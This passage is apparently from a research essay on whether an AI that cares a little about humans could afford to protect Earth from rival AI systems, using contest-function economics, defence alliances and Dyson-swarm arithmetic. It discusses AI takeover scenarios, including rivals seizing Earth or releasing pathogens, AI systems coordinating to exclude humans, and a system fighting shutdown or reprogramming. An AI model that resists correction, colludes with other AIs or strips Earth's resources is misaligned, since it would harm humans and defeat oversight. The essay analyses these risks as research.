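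If a rival's industry doubled and it could put all the extra industry into an attack, defending humans would take twice the resources, while sustaining them would take no more than before. A caring AI that set aside resources according to how much it valued humans could therefore have enough to sustain them but nowhere near enough to defend them. Having to defend multiple targets would increase the shortfall by raising k. If the caring AI alone delayed in an industrial race, the shortfall would also increase, because the rival would become larger and the caring AI smaller.

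But the formula assumes that any rival able to attack would find it worthwhile. A rival that had to use up a tenth of its industry to seize Earth's sunlight would lose far more than it gained, so it would need some other reason to attack. Barten's scenario assumes such a reason. The hostile system is in conflict with defenders who are all on Earth, so an attack on the planet could destroy all its opponents.

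A rival that shared the solar system with a caring AI might gain little by destroying the human habitat. The attack would leave the caring AI's factories in space untouched and might give it a reason to retaliate. The rival would have more to gain if the caring AI kept much of its industry on Earth. It would also be more likely to attack if it could do so with very few resources, perhaps with an engineered pathogen, or if it wanted humans dead as an end in itself.

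## The view that protection comes with security an AI needs anyway

An AI system that shares the solar system with rivals has to defend its own factories and computers whether or not any humans exist. On the third view of the protection cost, those defences already provide most of the protection humans need, so only the extra cost of extending them to humans should count.

### The extra cost and the total cost

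Let D be the share of its resources that a caring AI would spend on keeping itself safe, and D′ the share it would spend on keeping both itself and humans safe. The protection cost is the difference:

p = D′ − D

Barten's rule, under which defenders must be able to beat the largest attack anyone could mount, is about the total, D′. If a strong rival forces the caring AI to put a tenth of its resources into its own defence, the AI would have to do so even if it placed no value on humans.

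Counting only the difference makes protection look much less demanding, but for an AI that cares very slightly, the two defences would still have to overlap almost perfectly. If D is a tenth and the caring budget is one millionth, then even ignoring upkeep, covering humans could add no more than one part in 100,000 to the resources the AI uses for defence, and an addition of 1 percent would be 1,000 times that limit.

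The extra cost of protecting humans can still depend on the rival's strength. If protecting humans always adds 1 percent to the caring AI's spending on its own defence, a rival strong enough to double that spending also doubles the extra cost. The extra cost is independent of the rival's strength only if protecting humans adds nothing, or a fixed amount regardless of the force's size.

### Copying a rival's methods

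The third view assumes that a caring AI could compete successfully with rivals that place no value on humans. Christiano's strategy-stealing argument gives a reason to think so. The name comes from a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a plan that was sure to win, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same plan. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a plan.

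Christiano applies the idea more loosely to the long-run future. For any strategy that an AI system with the wrong goals might use to influence that future, a similarly sized group of humans should have a comparable one that gains them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can use later for whatever they turn out to want. If a rival gets ahead by building solar collectors, the humans can have their own AI systems build collectors too, and the humans can decide later what to do with the energy. A caring AI could do the same on its own behalf.

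The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that matching a rival's influence is a good plan only if it gets you most of what you want. He also doubted that AI systems that defer to people could keep up, because they would have to respect their users' mistakes. A caring AI that acted on its own judgement would avoid that handicap, but it might lose influence if it cared less than average about the distant future. Christiano accepts that anyone with such priorities will have less influence over that future, though he expects this to be a one-time loss. Dai thinks a one-time loss could still forfeit much of the universe's potential value. An AI that spends resources on people alive today would take this kind of loss, but it would be very small if the AI spent only a millionth of its resources on them.

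A fair share of influence would not by itself keep anyone safe, because a caring AI could still control half of the solar system after losing the one planet it was trying to protect.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman worked through a similar contest in 2012. Two civilisations start spreading from neighbouring stars at about the same time, in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Both send probes that reach a star, build more probes from the material there and launch them towards other stars.

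Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast as the Locusts. They could delay spending on welfare until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies. Before then, their only handicap would be that every probe has to carry an instruction to spend on welfare eventually. Shulman supposes that this instruction might add a billionth to the data on board and slow the probe by a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

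Even a handicap that small would be decisive in an endless race. But because the universe is expanding, probes can reach only galaxies within a few billion light-years, so the Locusts would eventually run out of galaxies to claim. Shulman also expects the probes to keep their original aims, because computers can compare copies and correct errors far more reliably than living things can. If he is right, the selection Hendrycks fears would have little variation to act on.

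One reader objected that the Eudaimonians would also have to defend what they had settled. If defence were inefficient, they might have to use all their resources for attack and defence just to survive, leaving none for welfare. Shulman replied that the distances between stars are very large. He could imagine attacks disrupting some very long-term plans, such as extracting a star's energy slowly over trillions of years, when lower temperatures would allow more computing. But the Eudaimonians could at least use up their resources quickly.

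This answer suits someone who wants a large amount of happiness and doesn't mind when it happens, because nobody can steal energy that its owner has already used. But it works poorly for keeping particular people alive, because if a caring AI used up all of Earth's resources within a century, the people on Earth would then have nothing to live on. Uploads might fare better, since a mind running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through eighty years in about a month.

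In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic about defence, at least against invaders. He assumes that even a moderately developed settlement around a star could hold them off for much less than they would have to spend. He allows, however, that long-distance weapons might be affordable if they were meant only to destroy the settlement. His assumptions describe life at the edge of a wave of colonisation a million years from now, and he claims only that there is at least a 5 percent chance that they fit at least 5 percent of our descendants.

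### Rules that secure everyone's property

Humans might not need their own protection if the AI systems had settled on rules about who owns what. Christiano has remarked that if property were really secure, anyone with some land and resources could ignore the race to build AI and take things slowly. He thinks people can't do this now, partly because of violent conflict and partly because most of the universe's resources are unclaimed and will go to whoever gets there first. Secure property would not give humans a share of those unclaimed resources, but they could survive without one if they kept Earth.

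AI systems would have their own reasons to want such rules, because fighting is wasteful. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by a law professor and a philosopher (Salib and Goldstein 2026), gives the example of a war between humans and AI systems that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side would get 40 percent on average, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that.

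But each side might still attack for fear that the other will. In Salib and Goldstein's model, both sides attack by default. AI companies want to switch off or reprogram a system with the wrong goals, the system wants to stop them, and each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that the law let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Humans and AI systems could then make billions of small exchanges, such as computing power for a medicine. Both sides would gain a little from each exchange, and could value the prospect of many more above winning a war.

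The example assumes that the sides are evenly matched, but the same arithmetic works when they are not. Suppose humans had one chance in a thousand of winning and the war would destroy a thousandth of all resources. The AI systems could then expect to get 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8 percent, of all resources by fighting. They would prefer peace only if humans took less than about 0.2 percent, which is still vastly more than humans need. But if humans had no chance of winning and could do no damage, the AI systems would have no reason of this kind to leave them anything.

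Trade could still give the AI systems a reason, depending on what they are short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible and which is better than people at every task. If its supply of computer chips is the limit, it may pay people to look after its servers, because any chip controlling a maintenance robot could be finding primes instead. If energy is the limit, it would do better to seize all power production and let people starve, because people use energy too. Salib and Goldstein hope that a powerful system would overcome an energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors. But a system that had captured nearly all of the Sun's output would still be short of energy if it also had a use for the small share that reaches Earth.

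Even when trade is worthwhile, peace isn't certain. Salib and Goldstein compare the situation to a stag hunt, a standard game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag by working together, but a hunter who expects the others to leave does better to chase a hare alone. Lasting cooperation and mutual attack are likewise both stable, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Legal rights could help by showing the AI systems that humans intend to cooperate.

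### Who the rules would cover

AI systems could also keep such rules among themselves and leave humans out. Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal might stop working if AI systems could easily coordinate with large numbers of their own copies. European governments made rules of this kind at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on how to claim territory on the African coast without fighting one another. No African ruler took part, and the agreement did nothing to protect Africans from the governments that signed it.

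A moderately powerful AI system might still object to excluding humans from protection, because if the rules covered only those strong enough to retaliate, it could lose its own property as soon as it fell behind. The most powerful systems would have less reason to object, since they have less to fear. The less powerful systems could also agree to protect every AI system, however weak, and still exclude humans.

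An AI that cares about humans could avoid the problem by claiming Earth as its property. Seizing the planet would then break the rules, just as seizing one of the AI's factories would. The other systems would presumably count Earth as part of its share, so it would have to give up something of similar value elsewhere. If sunlight were all that mattered, this would be a little less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. As long as everyone kept the rules, the resources needed for protection would depend on the value of Earth, however strong the rivals were.

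This protection would leave humans dependent on the caring AI that owns Earth. Property rules that stopped a rival from taking the planet would also let the owner sell it or take it apart. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI's early assurances about caring for people are not enough, because its successors would have to care too.

### Adding one more ally

Economists have studied a similar problem in military alliances, where a country that already has an army or nuclear weapons may use them to protect others. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) finds that the extra cost of protecting another country depends on the kind of defence.

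Nuclear retaliation can cover an additional ally for nothing. Once a country has missiles that can reach an aggressor, their power to deter doesn't depend on how many allies they protect, provided that retaliation is automatic and believable. A sixteenth ally doesn't use up any of the deterrence that protects the other fifteen. (Belief may be hard to secure. A Cato Institute (2023) paper cites new research that questions the use of "tripwires", small forces meant to draw a protector into any war against its ally.)

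An army guarding a longer border, by contrast, has fewer soldiers at each point, and concentrating them in one place leaves gaps elsewhere. Sandler and Murdoch call this "force thinning".

Geography determines how much thinning there is. Sandler and Murdoch imagine three square countries in a row, each of which pays one unit to guard each of its sides. Together they pay twelve units if each defends itself separately, but only eight as allies, because they can leave the borders between them open.

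Suppose a caring AI's territory is one such square and it has 120 units of troops, or 30 on each side. If it takes in a neighbouring square where humans live, it has six sides to guard with 20 units each, and would need 60 more units to get back to 30 a side. If the human square is somewhere else, the AI has eight sides to guard with 15 units each, and would need 120 more. It could protect the humans from invasion with no extra troops only if its own territory completely surrounded them. A solar system has no such borders, but ships and interceptors near the AI's factories would similarly be of little use to people far away.

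Sandler and Murdoch judged in 2000 that the Baltic states had little to offer NATO and were unlikely to join, since only Lithuania bordered a member, and that border was 91 kilometres long. All three joined in 2004, so the existing members evidently had reasons to admit them that outweighed the geography. A caring AI would also have a reason to protect humans, but it might be willing to devote only a millionth of its resources to doing so.

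NATO's history also shows that protection that takes few resources can stop working when a rival grows stronger. The alliance at first relied on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which was believable because the United States could expect to destroy much of the Soviet arsenal in a first strike. This advantage shrank as the Soviet Union built up its forces, and in 1967 NATO adopted a policy of "flexible response" that relied on conventional troops as well as nuclear weapons. Members that neglected their conventional forces became weak points that might attract an attack. A caring AI far ahead of its rivals might be able to protect humans with a threat alone, but one that was only their equal might also need forces near Earth.

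### A planet that cannot hide

An AI system could protect itself in several ways, and humans would share in some of them much more than in others:

| What the caring AI does for its own security | How far this covers humans |
|---|---|
| Threatens to retaliate | Fully, if the threat includes them and rivals believe it |
| Watches rivals for signs of an attack | Largely, if it also watches for attacks on Earth |
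| Agrees on property rules | Only if the rules include them or their planet |
| Guards its factories | Only if they live close by |
| Hides, moves and keeps spare copies | Not at all |

The methods in the last row could be among the most attractive to an AI system. If it kept a thousand copies of itself at secret sites, it would survive even if a rival found and destroyed 990 of them. But the copies would not stop a missile on its way to Earth, however much the caring AI had spent on them.

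Movement helps machines in a similar way. Hanson notes that the further away a weapon is, the easier it is to evade by moving unpredictably. A computer in space could change course at random, but the Earth can't, and astronomers can calculate its position centuries ahead.

Suppose a caring AI could keep itself safe with 0.1 percent of its resources by hiding and copying itself, but would need 10 percent in total to defend Earth as well. Protecting humans would then take an extra 9.9 percent. A less mobile AI might already need to devote 9.9 percent to interceptors for its own safety. If it could use the same interceptors to defend Earth, protecting humans would take only an extra 0.1 percent. An AI that needs very few resources to protect itself may therefore need more additional resources to protect humans, because so little of its own defence helps them.

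The overlap would be greater if the caring AI kept important machines on Earth and had to defend them there. Interceptors around a data centre could also protect a nearby town from missiles, though not from a plague.

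## What sets the cost: the value of Earth or the strength of the rival

Barten's rule sets the defence by the largest possible attack, whether or not that attack would be worthwhile for the rival. Economists have formulas for conflicts that also account for what an attack costs and what it could win. In these formulas, the cost of protection can depend on the prize or on the rival's power, mainly according to what an attack costs the rival.

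### A formula for the chance of winning

In the most widely used contest function, each side's chance of winning depends on the ratio of what the two sides put in. If one side puts in three units and the other puts in one, their chances are three quarters and one quarter. The economist Gordon Tullock used this function to study people who spend money competing for favours such as a monopoly. Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the same idea applies to wars, lawsuits, election campaigns and quarrels between siblings.

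Suppose an attacker puts x units into an attack, the defender has already put d units into defence, and each unit of defence offsets t units of attack. Then

chance of success = x / (x + t·d)

Here t is the reciprocal of the offence-defence balance, so t is 3 when the balance is one third. At that balance, 300 units of attack have an even chance of beating 100 units of defence, and 900 units have a 75% chance.

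None of these economists applied the formula to AI systems guarding a planet. The numbers below illustrate how the formula works, but no one has measured t for a war between AI systems. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, knew of no attempt to estimate a contest function from data, even for human wars.

### When an attack costs the rival something

Let V be the value of the prize to the rival, and let c be what it loses for each unit it puts into the attack. The rival's expected profit is

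V·x / (x + t·d) − c·x

The first small piece of an attack adds the most to the chance of success, and each further piece adds less. If the first piece isn't worth its cost, no larger attack is either. Per unit, the first piece raises the expected gain by V/(t·d) and costs c. The rival therefore does not attack if

d ≥ V / (c·t)

This condition does not depend on the rival's total wealth, so a rival with nine tenths of all resources would stay away for the same reason as a rival with one tenth.

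Let total resources equal 1, and let V equal 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, Earth's share of the Sun's light. If the rival loses everything it sends (c = 1) and each unit of defence offsets one unit of attack (t = 1), a defence of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is enough. A caring AI with a budget of one millionth has more than 2,000 times that amount. If the rival loses only a thousandth of what it sends (c = 0.001), the defence has to be a thousand times larger, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, a little under half the budget.

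A defence this small could not stop a determined attacker. A rival that sent 5 percent of all resources against it would almost certainly win. But if the rival lost everything it sent, its losses would be worth about a hundred million times as much as the sunlight. This result holds only for rivals that weigh gains against losses. A rival that wanted humans dead for its own reasons would have a larger V.

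The same defence also works against any number of rivals that act separately. Tullock's formula extends to more contestants by adding everyone's effort to the denominator. If the others don't attack, each rival faces the same choice as a single rival would. If one does attack, the next has less to gain by joining in. A coalition would have to divide the same small prize among its members.

Spending less than V/(c·t) gives partial protection. The rival then chooses the attack with the highest expected profit:

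| Defence, as a share of V/(c·t) | What the rival spends, as a share of V | Its chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9 percent | 90 percent |
| 25 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| 81 percent | 9 percent | 10 percent |
| 98 percent | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 100 percent | Nothing | None |

The rival spends more as the defence grows to a quarter of the full amount, and less as it grows further. Zhuang and Bier (2007) found both reactions in a model of terrorism where the defender moves first. An attacker may try harder to make up for a lower chance of success, or give up because attacking is no longer worthwhile. A caring AI with only a weak defence could therefore face larger attacks on Earth as it strengthened that defence, even though each attack would be less likely to succeed.

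It matters that the defence is in place before the rival decides whether to attack. Hirshleifer shows that if both sides choose at the same moment under the ratio formula, peace can't last. When neither side has weapons, even a tiny force takes the whole prize, so one of them will build one. A caring AI that was confident it wouldn't be attacked would also be tempted to spend its defence budget on something else, which would make an attack worthwhile again.

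Fixed defences are one solution to this problem, since the rival can see them and their owner can't quickly turn them into something else. *Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) separates fortifications from offensive weapons for a similar purpose, and examines an outcome in which nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and all property is secure.

Fortifications also wear out or become obsolete, and the economist Herschel Grossman lists this among the factors that decide whether two states can settle a territorial dispute peacefully. If a caring AI had to rebuild its defences from nothing a hundred times, the total would be 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ when the rival loses everything it sends. When the rival loses only a thousandth, the total would be 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 45 times a budget of one millionth.

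### When the rival's force is free to use

Suppose instead that the rival can send a standing force, F, to Earth and bring it home undamaged, so it loses nothing by attacking. Any chance of success is then worth taking, and no defence will deter the rival.

The caring AI would have to make the attack fail. To hold the chance of success to 1 percent, it needs

F / (F + t·d) = 0.01, or d = 99F / t

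The defence needed now depends only on the rival's strength, not on the value of Earth. If F is 5 percent of all resources and t is 1, the defence would take 4.95, or almost five times everything that exists. If each unit of defence could offset a thousand units of attack, it would take about 0.005, which is possible but still about 5,000 times a budget of one millionth. A rival with twice the force would double these figures, and so would a second rival of the same size that joined the attack.

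Much of the defence is needed only to make safety nearly certain. At t = 1, accepting a 10 percent chance of defeat would reduce the defence from 4.95 to 0.45, and an even chance would reduce it to 0.05. *Predation, Efficiency, and Inequality* (Grossman and Kim, 2002) uses a similar formula for people who can either produce goods or live by stealing them. Producers use locks, walls and guards but tolerate some theft. In one example, with one thief for every four producers, producers use a fifth of their resources on guarding and keep 80 percent of what they make. With four times as many thieves, they use a third of their resources on guarding and keep two thirds of what they make. Guarding grows more slowly than the number of thieves because producers also let the thieves take more. A caring AI could accept such losses much more easily for a warehouse than for people's lives.

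The caring AI can choose between making the attack unprofitable and making it fail, whichever takes fewer resources. The table shows the smaller amount for a rival with a standing force of 5 percent:

| What the rival loses of the force it sends | Defence needed at t = 1 | Defence needed at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| A thousandth | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
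| A millionth | 0.00045 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A billionth | 0.45 | 0.00045 |
| Nothing | 4.95 | 0.005 |

If sunlight is all the rival stands to gain, its strength sets the cost only when it loses almost none of the force it sends. At t = 1, a budget of one millionth is enough as long as the rival loses at least one part in about 2,200 of that force. Fuel and wear might exceed that loss even without any fighting.

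### What makes an attack more or less worthwhile

Using a standing force is rarely free if the other side can shoot back, because losses in battle raise c. But these losses may be small where attackers have a big advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that such an advantage makes wars more likely but also smaller, quicker and less costly. Better weapons for attackers would make defence harder for a caring AI by lowering both t and c. If each fell to a tenth of its previous value, the AI would need a hundred times as much defence to deter an attack on Earth.

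A rival also takes a risk by sending its forces away from home. Suppose it owns 30 percent of all resources, and sending its standing force of 5 percent to Earth adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that a third AI system will seize everything it owns. Its expected loss is 0.00003. Dividing this by the force sent gives c = 0.0006, so a defence of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ would be enough to deter it at t = 1. Even a small risk from third parties can therefore bring the cost of protecting humans within a budget of one millionth. The risk would disappear if the rivals had a reliable truce, so peace among AI systems that don't care about humans could make humans less safe.

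Strategic gains raise the defence needed because they enlarge the prize. If taking Earth would also give the rival an advantage worth 1 percent of all resources, the defence needed at c = 1 and t = 1 rises from less than a billionth to 1 percent, or 10,000 times the budget. The prize could be larger still while most industry is on Earth. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that winning a war can improve the winner's position for a long time, which a series of short-term settlements does not do. A side that cares a lot about the future may therefore fight even when settling would leave it better off today. AI systems that plan to last for billions of years might well care that much about the future.

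The prize can even include everything the two sides have. Garfinkel and Skaperdas compare a contest over a fixed prize with a contest over all that both sides produce. If the sides are equal and the ratio formula applies, each spends a quarter of the fixed prize on weapons. For a prize of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, that is about a tenth of a billionth of all resources. When the contest is over everything, each side spends half of what it owns. If a fight over Earth would decide who controlled the solar system, the prize would be everything both sides have, and it would no longer make sense to ask whether Earth's value or the rival's strength set the cost.

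The two sides in that second contest spend the same amount on weapons even if one is richer, as long as the poorer side has more than a third of the richer one's resources and both are equally good at producing things. Hirshleifer called this the "paradox of power". The poorer side has less to lose by giving up production, so it puts a larger share of its resources into fighting. A caring AI might do this to save itself, and humans would benefit to the extent that its weapons also protected them.

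A rival's wealth can also affect whether its victim invests in deterrence. *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) models two families over many generations, one of which can rob the other. While the robbers are relatively poor, their victims tolerate the thefts. The robbers then grow richer relative to their victims, until a later generation of victims is better off funding defences that deter robbery altogether. Even then, the defences slow the growth of the victims' capital. Humans could not tolerate early losses in this way if the rival took the air they breathed.

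Finally, the caring AI may have a standing force of its own. If this force is also 5 percent of all resources, is free to use and can cover Earth, a rival whose force is free to use would have an even chance at t = 1. The chance falls to 1 percent if t is 99, and protecting humans then takes no extra resources. The caring AI's force has a much greater effect if the rival's force is not quite free to use. At t = 1, a force of 5 percent around Earth would deter any rival that lost more than nine billionths of what it sent to capture the sunlight. If only a thousandth of that force could cover Earth, it would still deter a rival that lost more than nine millionths of what it sent. This case most favours the view that humans can share the protection an AI needs for itself. But if the caring AI moved its forces away from its own factories, it would face the same danger from third parties as its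 rival.

### When a small lead decides the battle

The ratio formula has some odd features. A side that spends nothing loses everything, however little its opponent spends. And at t = 1 an army of 101 soldiers has barely better odds than an army of 100. Hirshleifer thinks military experience points the other way, and he quotes the saying that "God is on the side of the larger battalions". He proposes a second formula in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts. With the factor t added to allow for an advantage in defence, it becomes

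chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(h(t·d − x)))

Here e is about 2.718, and h measures how much a small lead matters. If h is 100, a lead of one percent of all resources multiplies a side's odds of winning by 2.7.

Against a standing force that is free to use, holding the chance of success to 1 percent now takes

d = (F + 4.6/h) / t

With F at 0.05, h at 100 and t at 1, this comes to 0.096, compared with 4.95 under the ratio formula. The caring AI now needs a fixed lead over its rival rather than 99 times the rival's strength. If the rival's force doubled, the defence would rise to 0.146, compared with 9.9 under the ratio formula. The size of the defence still depends on the rival's strength and not on the value of Earth. Even if t were 1,000, the defence would take about 100 times a budget of one millionth.

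If attacks are costly and a tiny lead is enough to win, the rival has to match the defence before it has much chance. Matching it costs c·t·d, so the rival won't attack once this is more than V. The caring AI therefore needs about V/(c·t), just as it did under the ratio formula. But falling short is riskier under the difference formula. If the caring AI has only 90 percent of that amount, the rival has about a 5 percent chance of success under the ratio formula, whereas under the difference formula it could spend slightly more than 90 percent of what Earth is worth to it and win almost certainly. An AI that was unsure how much a rival wanted Earth would then need a good margin for error.

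Hirshleifer's formula also allows two outcomes that the ratio formula rules out when both sides choose at the same time. In one of his examples, two sides compete for a prize worth 100 to each, h is 0.04, and neither spends anything. In another, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66 and has a 93 percent chance of winning, while the second spends nothing and still has a 7 percent chance.

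The peaceful outcome would do little to reassure humans, because when neither side spends anything, the difference formula gives each an even chance of the prize, or half of it. Two neighbours might accept dividing a disputed valley this way, but a caring AI that gave up half of humanity would not have protected humans. The formula is more useful for comparing forces that are already fighting than for a planet that is safe until someone attacks it.

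Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to fit an open and uniform battlefield where everyone is well informed and weapons stay effective. He expects the difference formula to fit conflicts with refuges, poor information and winners who become tired or distracted. By this test, a planet in plain view of its attackers would fit the ratio formula better. Scattered shelters deep underground might fit the difference formula better, since a rival would have trouble finding everyone even after it had won.

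A more general version of the ratio formula raises each side's effort to a power, m, which measures how decisive an advantage is. Suppose t = 1 and the rival has a free force of 5 percent, or 0.05. To hold the rival to a 1 percent chance of success, the caring AI needs a force of 4.95 when m is 1, about 0.5 when m is 2, and about 0.23 when m is 3. As m grows without limit, the larger force always wins, so the caring AI needs only slightly more than 0.05. The force needed to make a costly attack unprofitable changes much less, staying between V/(2c·t) and V/(c·t) for any m of at least 1.

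If m is less than 1, though, no defence can deter the rival completely, because a very small raid always has a better chance of success than its size would suggest. With m at one half and a defence of ten times V/(c·t), the rival would still gain from launching a raid with about a 4 percent chance of success. The claim that a small prize needs only a small defence therefore depends on small attacks having little chance of success. Hirshleifer cites a study of battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which found that extra troops were most valuable when the two sides were nearly equal. This suggests that small attacks are rarely worthwhile, but the evidence comes from armies fighting with tanks and infantry and may not apply to AI systems.

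### When both sides keep investing

These calculations treat t as a fixed number. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that most writers on the subject make the same assumption. These writers assume that if $3 million of attack just offsets $1 million of defence, $6 million will offset $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens if the balance changes as both sides spend more.

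In their example of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several points along a border. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops in a few places, up to the point where crowding makes them get in each other's way and become an easy target for artillery. Defenders behind cover have an advantage, so the attacker must outnumber them where it tries to break through.

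They apply similar reasoning to flaws in software. A "zero day" is a flaw that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Both sides search at random, and the defender repairs whatever it finds.

The table shows the results of their formulas when both sides invest equally. The invasion has ten points of attack, at most one unit of troops fits at each point, and the attacker needs twice the defender's numbers to break through. The software has ten flaws, and a unit of effort finds one on average.

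| Investment by each side | Troops that break through | Zero days the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both examples, growth in investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. When investment is low, the attacker can exploit gaps in the defence. As it rises, the defender fills those gaps until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940, might have done better if both sides had spent more, because cost was one reason France did not extend it.

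Unlike the ratio formula, the invasion formula also allows for a defence that no attacker can break. Once the defender has five units of troops, even a rival a thousand times as rich can't break through, because it can't fit enough troops at any one point. The cost of defence then depends on how many places there are to cover, not on the rival's strength or the value of the prize. The same is true of software once the defender has found every flaw.

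Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- The defender wins at any point that it covers fully.
- With enough investment, it can cover every point.
- With less investment, there are gaps that the attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and succeeds to some extent if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. A defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors around the target, and interceptors that close together would destroy one another. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping the missile it aims at. If 100 missiles face 200 interceptors, on average one missile gets through and hits the target. If 10,000 missiles face 20,000 interceptors, 100 get through. To keep the average at one, the defender would need 40,000 interceptors. An arsenal 100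 times larger therefore requires 200 times as many interceptors, so the cost of protection can rise even faster than the rival's power.

The models are deliberately simple, and each covers only one round of fighting. The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed several of their assumptions about invasions and software and found the same overall pattern. They also note that the defender would do better if automatic tools led both sides to the same flaws.

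A swarm of armed defensive drones might be able to hover in place, coordinate closely and deal with several attackers in turn, which interceptor missiles can't do. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider it plausible, but far from certain, that a defender with enough drones could fill the whole space around a target. Their scenario is about defending a group of warships, and filling the space around a planet would take vastly more drones.

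## How the cost changes while industry is still on Earth

The half-billionth figure is the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, and Greenblatt's billionth is a share of everything AI systems could ever reach. No AI system would start with either total. Apart from satellites and a few probes, all existing industry is on Earth, so a rival that took over the planet today would get nearly everything anyone can currently reach.

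### How long Earth remains most of the prize

Of the 44 or so doublings between today's energy use and a complete Dyson swarm, the first 13 would bring industry level with all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The other 31 could happen only in space. As they did, Earth's share of the total would shrink:

| Sunlight collected in space | Earth's share of all sunlight within reach |
|---|---|
| None | All of it |
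| As much as reaches Earth | One half |
| 1,000 times as much (10 more doublings) | One thousandth |
| A million times as much (20 more) | One millionth |
| The whole output of the Sun (31 more) | Half a billionth |

If the collectors doubled every year, Earth's share would take about 20 years to fall from a half to a millionth. The defence needed to deter a rival shrinks in proportion to what the rival would gain, so a caring AI with a budget of one millionth might be unable to provide that defence for most of those 20 years.

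Upkeep also takes a larger share of resources in this period. Feeding everyone takes perhaps half a percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If that sunlight is all the AI has, this is 5,000 times a budget of one millionth. A patient AI could still stay within that budget by measuring it against the resources it expects to own eventually. It would then use much more than a millionth of its early resources to keep people alive, and would reach other stars slightly later. But it could not also use those early resources to compete with a rival.

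### Why a rival might use Earth first

The mines, power stations and chip factories are already on Earth, and anything sent into space has to be lifted out of its gravity. In a podcast interview, *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI system could leave Earth alone if it wanted to. But he said that one that didn't want to could start colonising the universe slightly earlier by using up the easily accessible energy on Earth's surface as it left.

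Some of that energy is in living things. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives an unchecked figure of ten days of sunlight for each square metre, which a rough calculation suggests is about right for land. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10²² joules. Spread over the land, this is about 130 million joules per square metre, or eight days of average sunlight. The oceans hold very little of it, so the average for the whole planet is two to three days. The total would power today's economy for about 35 years, but an economy 60 times larger would use it up in about seven months.

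In his reply to Soares, Christiano considered climate damage from rapid industrialisation more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. He also mentioned that an AI system might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, in which case resources elsewhere would be a poor substitute.

A commenter on the interview with Yudkowsky suggested that an AI system might prefer parts of the solar system with weaker gravity or stronger sunlight, and that it might leave Earth to avoid a conflict. Leaving is plausible for a system that expects serious resistance. But a system can send machines into space and still keep its factories on Earth, which would help it build those machines.

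The main reply to all these arguments is that sparing Earth causes a delay of only a month, which hardly matters to a system that plans for billions of years. This reply does not apply to an AI that is impatient or has a rival that could use the month to grow.

The harm done by waiting depends on how many doublings the AI misses. If industry doubles every year, an AI that waits a month misses a twelfth of a doubling. If it doubles every week, a month's wait leaves the AI with about a twentieth of the industry of a rival that kept growing, and it would miss a twelfth of a doubling by waiting just 14 hours. Christiano remarked that people who expect extremely fast development should think of the delay in hours or days.

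Soares does not expect long fights over resources. He suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it would be for one AI system to gain a decisive advantage, which would keep such fights short.

### The heat limit

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Earth has to become warmer to radiate more.

Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight (a terawatt is a trillion watts) and radiates the same amount when its temperature is steady. The power radiated by a warm object is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, T, which counts from absolute zero. If industry adds heat equal to a small fraction f of the absorbed sunlight, the temperature therefore rises by about

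ΔT = T × f / 4

Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvin (−18°C). At f = 0.01, the temperature rise is 255 × 0.01 / 4, or about 0.6 degrees. Using the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin instead gives about 0.7 degrees.

Neither figure includes feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. These effects would probably bring the warming to between one and two degrees.

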